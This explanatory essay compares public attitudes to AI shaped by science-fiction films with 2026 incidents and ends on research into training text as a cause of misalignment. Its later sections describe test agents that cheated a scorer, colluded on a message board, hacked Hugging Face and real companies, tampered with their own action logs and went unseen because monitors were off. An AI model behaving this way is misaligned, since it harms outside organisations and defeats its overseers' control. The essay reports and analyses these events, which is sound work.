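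The share of people who expect mostly harm is about the same as it was almost forty years ago. The exact match is a coincidence, since Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025, and its wording may differ from the older question. Fewer people now expect mostly good, and many more expect equal amounts of harm and good.

Few Americans in 1987 had knowingly used anything called AI, so those who were pessimistic about it are very unlikely to have become so from using it. *The Terminator*, released three years earlier, may have contributed, but so may news reports, bad experiences with ordinary computers or a general suspicion of new inventions.

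Between 1983 and 2003, the National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. GovAI's *Trend across time*, which describes an updated version of the question, concluded that Americans did not expect technology to disrupt the labour market more over time. That conclusion predates ChatGPT, and the rise in Pew's figure from 64% to 71% in two years suggests that it may no longer be true.

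### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a medium's recurring content shapes what audiences believe about the world. Its founders studied television as a whole, but later researchers looked at particular genres, reasoning that crime dramas and science fiction show their viewers different worlds. If the theory is right and most films about AI are frightening, people who watch more science fiction should be more afraid of AI.

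Several American surveys have found almost the opposite. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 adults in February 2024 about two technologies that do not yet exist: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which means changing another planet so that people could live on it. Respondents used a four-step scale to rate how often they watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

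Each step up the viewing scale went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.16 points more support for terraforming. Someone who watched almost daily would be nearly a point more favourable to mind uploading than someone who rarely watched. Brewer and Cuddy controlled for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and total viewing. Watching more science fiction also went with a slightly stronger belief that people would develop terraforming, but it had no significant link with the belief that they would develop mind uploading.

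This is odd if dark stories simply make people afraid, because some of the best-known stories about mind uploading are horrifying. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copies of people's minds as imprisoned servants. Brewer and Cuddy suggest that even a menacing story can give viewers a vivid idea of what a technology might do for them. Their example is *Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that made people enthusiastic about virtual reality.

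Neither technology could disobey its owner, but studies of AI itself have found similar results. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who consumed more science fiction were more likely to support AI. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,035 Americans, found that viewers of science fiction were also more likely to support programs that generate images.

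*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends cultivation research to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. The study considers both what people estimate about AI's development and how they feel about it. A film could affect one without the other. A viewer might leave *The Terminator* thinking that intelligent machines will arrive sooner, but be no more afraid of them. The study's subtitle describes "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment. If news and entertainment do affect people differently, asking only how worried people are would miss part of the effect.

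### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys can count attitudes but cannot show how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom were studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

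The students found it easy to imagine bad futures, often taken from films. Many named *The Terminator*, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One man thought *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

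The good futures students imagined were vaguer and much more modest than the bad ones. They hoped for better health care, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories about good futures with AI.

Most of the students did not believe the films. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic. Six thought it was completely unrealistic, and the rest thought it exaggerated real problems. They thought the worst scenarios were unlikely and usually put them one or two hundred years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed far too negative. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with programs such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

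The interviews covered a small group of educated young people, so they can't yield an effect size or show how common the pattern is in Hungary, let alone elsewhere. But they are good evidence that people can use a film to describe a danger without treating the film as a forecast. It is therefore risky to infer from someone's joke about *The Terminator* that their fear came from the film.

The explanation for the imagination gap is less certain. Happiness may simply be harder to describe than disaster, whatever films people have seen. Many more readers know Dante's *Inferno* than his *Paradiso*, and one of the students said that a bad future had more drama than one where everybody was satisfied. Researchers could test this by asking students to imagine good and bad futures for something that films have mostly ignored, such as dentistry. If the bad futures were again much more detailed, a shortage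 of cheerful robot films could not be the whole explanation.

### Which comes first, the fear or the film?

Even if a survey found that people who watched more films about killer machines were more afraid of AI, the films might not be the cause, because people who already fear AI may be more likely to watch them.

A survey could find more distrust of technology among people who watch films about killer machines than among people who don't, even if the films had changed no one's opinion. For example, half of a group of 1,000 people might already distrust technology. If 60% of that half choose to watch the films, compared with 30% of the others, the audience contains 300 people who distrust technology and 150 who do not, so two-thirds of it is distrustful. Of the 550 people who don't watch, 200 are distrustful, or about 36%. The survey would therefore find a gap of about 30 percentage points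 between viewers and non-viewers.

Bias can also hide an effect. If people who are afraid of AI avoid frightening films, a survey could find no difference even though the films scared many of those who watched. A third factor might also cause both the viewing and the attitude. A technology enthusiast may watch more science fiction and be more willing to upload her mind, which would explain Brewer and Cuddy's results without any influence from films. Brewer and Cuddy acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether viewing shapes attitudes or attitudes shape viewing. They add that few people are likely to have opinions about terraforming strong enough to determine what they watch. That is true, but people may have strong opinions about technology in general.

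A researcher can avoid this problem by deciding at random who watches what. The groups should then differ only by chance before the film, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the film.

### "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, first used random assignment to test the phrase "killer robots". In 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Opponents called the name a scare tactic. Carpenter replied in an article for Duck of Minerva that it could be one only if the words made people more afraid.

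A researcher surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. Half read about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign for a ban, referred to either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording changed the answers only slightly, within the margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons either way, and nearly 40% strongly opposed them.

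In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young published an experiment that also covered films, which they summarised for Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about killer robots on screen made people more hostile to real ones, the half who saw the list first should have been more hostile.

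On the whole, people who answered questions about films first were no more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the phrase "killer robots" again made no difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter concluded that films strongly affect science fiction fans but have no significant effect on the general public.

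The study's design does not fully support the first part of that conclusion. Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, but people had chosen for themselves which films to watch over many years, so the fans' greater hostility is only a correlation. The effect of question order is better evidence that reminding fans of the films affects their answers, but it depends on a small part of the sample. If the most devoted tenth counted as fans, there would be about 50 of them in each group, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

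The fans' hostility to weapons is compatible with the surveys in which viewers of science fiction were more favourable to technology. Someone who has seen many robots on screen may like the idea of a program that draws pictures but dislike one that shoots people. Watching science fiction might make people take a technology more seriously without changing how much they like machines in general.

### Did the campaigners create the fear?

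For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and took part in its main events as an observer. Such fieldwork can show why activists choose certain words and images, which a survey of the public cannot.

Campaigners did use films. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas, the campaign's website carried an article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". But frightening the public does not seem to have been the main purpose. In the discussion below her Duck of Minerva article, Carpenter wrote that her conversations with people in the campaign suggested the label "killer robot" was always more about getting journalists' attention, which she thought it had done. She concluded that the organisations were channelling a popular concern, "not manufacturing it".

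Her survey supports her, at least on the label, since people who read the neutral phrase were just as hostile. Calling the weapons robots may have added little because people had already read in the question that machines would choose whom to kill, which is alarming whatever the weapons are called.

The survey does not show where the hostility came from. Respondents had lived with *The Terminator* for almost thirty years, and nobody could compare them with Americans who had never heard of it. Young and Carpenter have some evidence, because they let people explain their opinions in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill. However, Obozintsev, who tested different ways of presenting AI for a thesis at the University of Delaware, thought that participants' answers reflected the threatening computers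 and killer robots of popular entertainment. People do not always know where their opinions come from, so neither set of answers is conclusive.

A commenter on Carpenter's article had the opposite worry, that comic-book language would make a serious subject look silly. Vicsek and Pinter likewise suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. Carpenter found no sign of this effect in her survey either.

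### An evening with a helpful robot

Randomly assigning people to watch a whole film is harder than changing a phrase, and few researchers have done it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed one of two films to 56 people aged 18 to 33, most of them women. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory whose domestic robot becomes his friend. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about three journalists who interview a man with a time machine. Everyone answered questions about robots that care for the elderly immediately afterwards and again about two weeks later.

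| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Difference right after the robot film | Difference after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How clear an idea people had of such robots | 1.00 higher | 0.97 higher |
| How willing they were to use one | 0.16 higher, not significant | 0.12 higher, not significant |

The film gave people a lasting and much clearer idea of what a robot carer might do, but it did not detectably make them more willing to use one.

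Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. People with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that such robots suited their values, and those who felt this were more willing to use them. They estimate that this indirect effect raised willingness by 0.30 points immediately after the film. But the total increase was only 0.16, so the film's other effects must have lowered willingness by a net 0.14. The researchers suggest that understanding a technology better may also put people off it.

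The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect on clarity, because the researchers assigned the film at random but not clarity or personal values. A person who already liked robots might have paid more attention to the film and come away with a clearer idea.

The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect on willingness. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

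people per group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With 28 people in each group, a researcher would reliably detect only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a single film. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 400 people per group. The film could therefore have had an influence even though the result was not significant.

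The robot in *Robot & Frank* is helpful, so the experiment doesn't show that a film about a murderous machine makes people afraid. It shows that a film can change how people picture a machine, and that the effect can last at least two weeks. Appel and colleagues accept that a story about human arrogance and dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

They also describe two earlier experiments. In the first, by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In the second, by David Rapp and colleagues, people read stories containing information they could use in a later quiz about the real world. They used information from fantastic stories, but less than from everyday ones. The students in Budapest discounted films in a similar way, which suggests that audiences partly separate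 what they learn from science fiction from what they believe about the world.

### How to test the two readings on viewers

None of these researchers asked viewers whether they took a killer machine literally or as a symbol of work, companies or something else. Pollsters ask about jobs and about loss of control without mentioning films. Young and Carpenter asked people which films they had seen, but not what they thought the films were about. Critics have written at length about what the machines mean to audiences, but hardly anyone has checked those interpretations with viewers.

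*Alien* would be a good film for an experiment because Ripley learns about the company's orders from text on a computer screen. An editor could make a second version by changing that text and a few lines of dialogue, so that Ash decides to keep the creature for his own reasons instead of following his employer's instructions. Researchers could show each version to 400 people and an unrelated film to another 400, then ask everyone how much they trust large companies and how likely they think an AI system is to act against its owner's wishes.

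If viewers see Ash as a symbol of the company, the original should reduce their trust in companies more than the altered version does. If they take him literally, the altered version should make them more worried about disobedient machines. Both effects could occur, but in different people. Using a frightening film would also let the researchers test whether the fear lasts for two weeks, which Appel and colleagues could not do.

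Displacement would be harder to test, because people who displace a fear are not supposed to know they are doing it, so asking them what the machine stands for would not help. But Chiang's thought about Denmark suggests another experiment. Researchers could ask a random half of a large group to imagine in detail that they had a guaranteed income and free health care for life, and then ask everyone about AI. If fear of rogue machines is a displaced fear of losing a livelihood, it should fall in that half along with worry about jobs. If only the worry about jobs fell, that would be evidence that people who say they fear losing control of AI do fear it.

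## How the films compare with recorded events

Records of what machines have done can help answer whether they are dangerous, a question that audience surveys cannot settle. If the literal reading is a good forecast, capable AI systems will sometimes do harm that nobody asked them to do. On the economic reading, companies will put growth before safety and machines will take people's jobs. Events in 2026 bear on all three predictions.

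### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, meaning that each model planned and carried out many steps on its own. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program using one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

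OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before July. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found a way to leave a message where other agents would see it. The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

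The agents also found a way onto the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. Many of the agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Over the following week, agents broke into OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to part of it. OpenAI investigated only after a security alert on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

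### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first day for full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

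METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents. Nothing in these accounts suggests hostility. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the email as manipulative, although the group was by then using stolen access to someone else's computer. A few agents refused to take part. Three to six considered alerting a human, but none did.

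This evidence about motive has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for three investigators to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out things that influenced it. Still, Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own records. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and thought the agent was trying to get the test's solutions. METR puts more weight on the scorer, but on either account the agent was trying to pass the test by cheating.

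### Anthropic's models and the real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic announced a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

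Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, the internet was available. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a flag, with no stated limits on where they could look.

The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on each time. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed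 the year as 2026. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The computer in *WarGames* also fails to distinguish an exercise from the real world. At NORAD in 1979, a simulated attack reached the live screens and fooled the officers, whereas Anthropic's models themselves mistook the real companies they encountered for part of a simulation.

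Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, or about 43 in a million. The figure comes from tests in which the models had orders to attack something and lacked their usual safeguards, so it cannot be applied to ordinary use. But it shows why a rare failure matters in software that companies run very many times.

### Film machines beside real systems

| | Machines in the films | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
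|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Often human in shape, though HAL and Colossus act through equipment | None | None |
| **Consciousness** | Obvious in the replicants, unclear in the *WarGames* computer | Unknown, and nothing they did required it | Unknown, and nothing they did required it |
| **Hatred of humans** | Present in Čapek's rebels, absent in Colossus | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| **Source of the goal** | Makers' orders, or desires the machine develops later | A test that OpenAI set, then requests from other agents | A test that Anthropic set |
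| **Coordination** | Colossus joins its Soviet counterpart, but most film machines act alone or in small groups | About 1,200 shared a message board and 700 joined the attack | None reported |
| **Who was in charge** | An army, a company or an owner, until the machine takes over | OpenAI, which did not notice the attack while it was under way | Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew the internet was available |
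| **Harm done** | From a single murder to the near-extinction of humanity | Break-ins at Hugging Face, OpenAI and elsewhere, and some private data copied | Break-ins at three organisations, with data and passwords taken |

These events include nothing like the robot's body, its hatred or its killings, and no wish to rule people. They therefore don't support taking every detail of *The Terminator* literally.

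A looser literal reading fits the events much better. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal people had given them by means they knew those people had forbidden. They also cooperated without permission. At least 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied had tampered with the record of their own actions, in small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. Someone who had learned from *Colossus* to expect a machine that keeps pursuing its goal, defies its makers and seeks allies among other machines would have been less surprised than someone who had dismissed the film as a Cold War allegory.

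The incident also bears on instrumental convergence. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access, information and passwords because these might be useful to the group, much as the argument predicts about resources. The argument also predicts that agents will resist shutdown, but these agents recruited one another for experiments that would probably end their own runs, and one gave another the go-ahead on condition that it accepted "permadeath". When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, some of the remaining agents noted this and decided to wait. HAL would not have accepted its own shutdown or simply waited. The agents' behaviour does not contradict the argument, which says only that staying on is useful as a means to a goal. They had come to treat the group's success as part of their goal, and the group could go on without them.

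The harm was much smaller than anything in the films, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects worse. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he wrote that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a forecast by the head of a company that sells AI and promotes itself as cautious. The events of July are stronger evidence that such a swarm would misbehave than of how much it could do against defenders who were expecting it.

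### Bad tests or disobedient machines?

Many people have explained these incidents as failures by companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, contrasted "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" with what he considers the truth, a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. His counterpart in Alabama had already accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight", in a statement from the office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026). A manager at the security firm Forescout makes a milder version of the case in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. He argues that instructions cannot make up for weak barriers, and that a persistent agent will find any route its testers have left open. (Forescout sells protection for computer networks, so the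 diagnosis suits it.)

Anthropic similarly calls its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and set-up around a model. This description is convenient for Anthropic but mostly fair, because the models had orders to attack, false information about where they were and no list of forbidden targets. It is least convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

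The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well. ExploitGym's instructions told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that other methods would fail. METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. OpenAI concedes that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

One way to separate the two causes is to vary each while holding the other roughly constant. Weak barriers do not explain everything, because systems that met them behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents found the same message board as the others and left. Anthropic's unreleased model stopped in a situation where Opus 4.7 kept going, though the company warns that the cases were not a controlled comparison. Barriers and safeguards still mattered a great deal. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could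 fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

Blaming the machine partly means blaming the company, because the company made the machine. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. It also thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training that taught models to work in teams. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Like the cleaning robot that earns its reward by turning its camera to the wall, the model learned from its scores to pursue something its makers did not intend. The fault is both in OpenAI's training and in what the model pursues.

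A breach in the autumn is a further reason not to blame everything on the culture of large AI companies. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes how ARTEX, an AI tool that searches for security flaws, got into the American technology firm WorkOS on 25 October and took customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with parts of sales conversations. A security researcher, who was not competing to bring a product to market, then said that he had been testing the tool and that it had left its test environment by accident. Nobody has explained publicly how it got out, so he may have set up the test badly.

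Some suspected cases of rogue machines turn out to have ordinary causes. In November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US air traffic agency. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology business suspected superintelligence, though Mullin was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the causes found so far are a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Large incident counts also need careful interpretation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but an incident under investigation may be anything from a break-in to a false alarm.

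### Warnings, pledges and pauses

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared software service, and OpenAI's security staff cleared out the old message board when they rebuilt the service. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as an admission that it missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

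The events closely resemble *Westworld*, but Crichton's managers know their machines are malfunctioning and stay open for the sake of business. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance. The tests were also part of its safety work, and most of the models were not for sale. The record therefore supports carelessness as an explanation better than greed, unless investigators find that commercial pressure was why nobody had turned on the monitors.

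The companies' promises are a better test of the economic reading. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The two imaginary companies follow the same reasoning when each skips its safety tests because the other will. Anthropic had presented itself as the cautious company, so its decision is good evidence that competition weakens safety commitments even among people who believe in them.

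Seven months later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on their pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take without falling behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other steps depend on rivals doing the same, so Amodei was in effect asking for a change of rules, which the example of the two companies also supports.

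OpenAI did pause more than once. In August it called a two-week halt to some of the training of models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. It said this came at significant cost. Then on 20 September an agent in training got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to a complaint that California later filed, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run went on for another two hours before anyone stepped in. Later that month the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the planned release of its next one.

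These pauses count against the crudest form of the economic reading, in which a company never gives up money for safety. Hardly any executives in the films make that sacrifice. However, OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into other people's computers, and it decided for itself when to start again.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke the state's law on unfair business practices and created a public nuisance by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the allegation that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave investigators that figure but had publicly reported only 27 cases when California sued. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure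 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested any of the claims.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to contain systems that would do damage if they got out. His case therefore depends on a literal danger, like the case against the managers of *Westworld*, although he presents his as an alternative to science fiction.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a difficulty that all the major laboratories had found, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This weakens the claim that one company's culture is to blame, but it is otherwise little comfort, because a problem that every laboratory shares could come from the technology, the race between them, or both.

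California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, which would probably affect the company's behaviour more than the fine. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some legislators have proposed making independent security audits compulsory for the most powerful models. An audit that applied to everyone would reduce the advantage of skipping tests.

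### What has happened to jobs

The remaining forecast is that machines will replace workers. In *R.U.R.* they replace all of them, and nothing close to that has happened. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an update to their research on American employment, with a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". But they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, where it can do many of the tasks, was 19% below that of their peers.

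A gap like this does not by itself show how many jobs have gone. Suppose 100,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 100,000 in other jobs. If the exposed group falls to 81,000 and the other group stays the same, the gap is 19%. The gap is also 19% if the exposed group stays the same and the other group grows to about 123,000, even though no exposed job has disappeared.

The cause is also open to dispute. Software companies, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. A company that needs to save money often stops recruiting beginners before it dismisses experienced staff, so young people would have found fewer jobs even without AI. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers within the same company helps to rule out company-wide problems, but not a fall in demand for one kind of work. The evidence is therefore consistent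 both with machines beginning to replace human workers, as Domin, the manager in *R.U.R.*, promised, and with an ordinary slump in a few occupations.

If AI is the cause, the harm comes from machines that do what their owners want, and Mudede is right that the films have mostly neglected this kind of harm. Lawmakers have found it easier to regulate AI that manages workers than AI that replaces them. In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Employers there can still replace clerks with software, as long as a person makes the decision.

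## Stories about AI as a cause of AI behaviour

Stories about dangerous machines may help cause the behaviour they describe. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. That text includes plot summaries of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fiction about robot revolts and decades of argument about whether AI will turn on people. A model may therefore learn that an "AI" in certain kinds of scene lies or resists shutdown. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI and puts it in such a scene, it may continue the scene the way those stories usually do.

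Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. He argued for taking it seriously in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), which he posted under the name TurnTrout. Heffernan claims that fiction misled the people who worry about AI, whereas Turner's claim is about AI models, so researchers can test it by changing their training text.

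### From a description to behaviour

A model could learn that fictional computers lie and still not lie itself, just as people can read crime novels without becoming criminals. Several things have to happen for stories to affect its behaviour.

1. The pretraining text describes how AIs act, and the model learns to associate that conduct with the label "AI".
2. In later training, called post-training, developers teach the model to play an AI assistant and reward it for behaving well in the situations they thought to include.
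3. Someone uses the model in a situation unlike any of those.
4. With little to guide it from post-training, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in general.

A small experiment described in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* shows that a description alone can change how a model behaves. Researchers trained a model on text that said, among other things, that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes it. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

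Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which had published transcripts from an experiment in which a model deceived its trainers. While training Claude 4, the company found that the model sometimes took on the character of that deceptive AI, probably because the transcripts were in its training data. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour. The transcripts were research material, not fiction, so this case suggests that papers about misbehaving machines could affect AI behaviour as much as films about them.

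Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models often misbehave in ways that people had already predicted online. Those predictions may have helped cause the misbehaviour, but they may also simply have been correct, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for. The resemblance alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

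### Changing what a model trains on

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues describe their work as the first controlled study of the question. They trained models from scratch on different texts and compared the results. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a further stage used 50 billion more.

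The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile references to other intelligent non-human beings, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents written by other language models. In one set of documents, AIs facing difficult choices did what their developers wanted, and in the other they did not. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

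The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which the researchers had drawn from articles and similar sources. The documents left out the situations in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so that the researchers could test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

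| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned examples added only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

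When documents were spread throughout training, the aligned examples had by far the largest effect. They also worked on the held-out questions, so the model had not just memorised answers to particular situations. Most of the effect survived post-training, in which the researchers gave every model the same example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers.

The results for misaligned examples are less consistent. Adding them throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained this way made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, but they do not have a clear explanation. The misaligned examples did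 have a large and lasting effect when the researchers added them only near the end of training.

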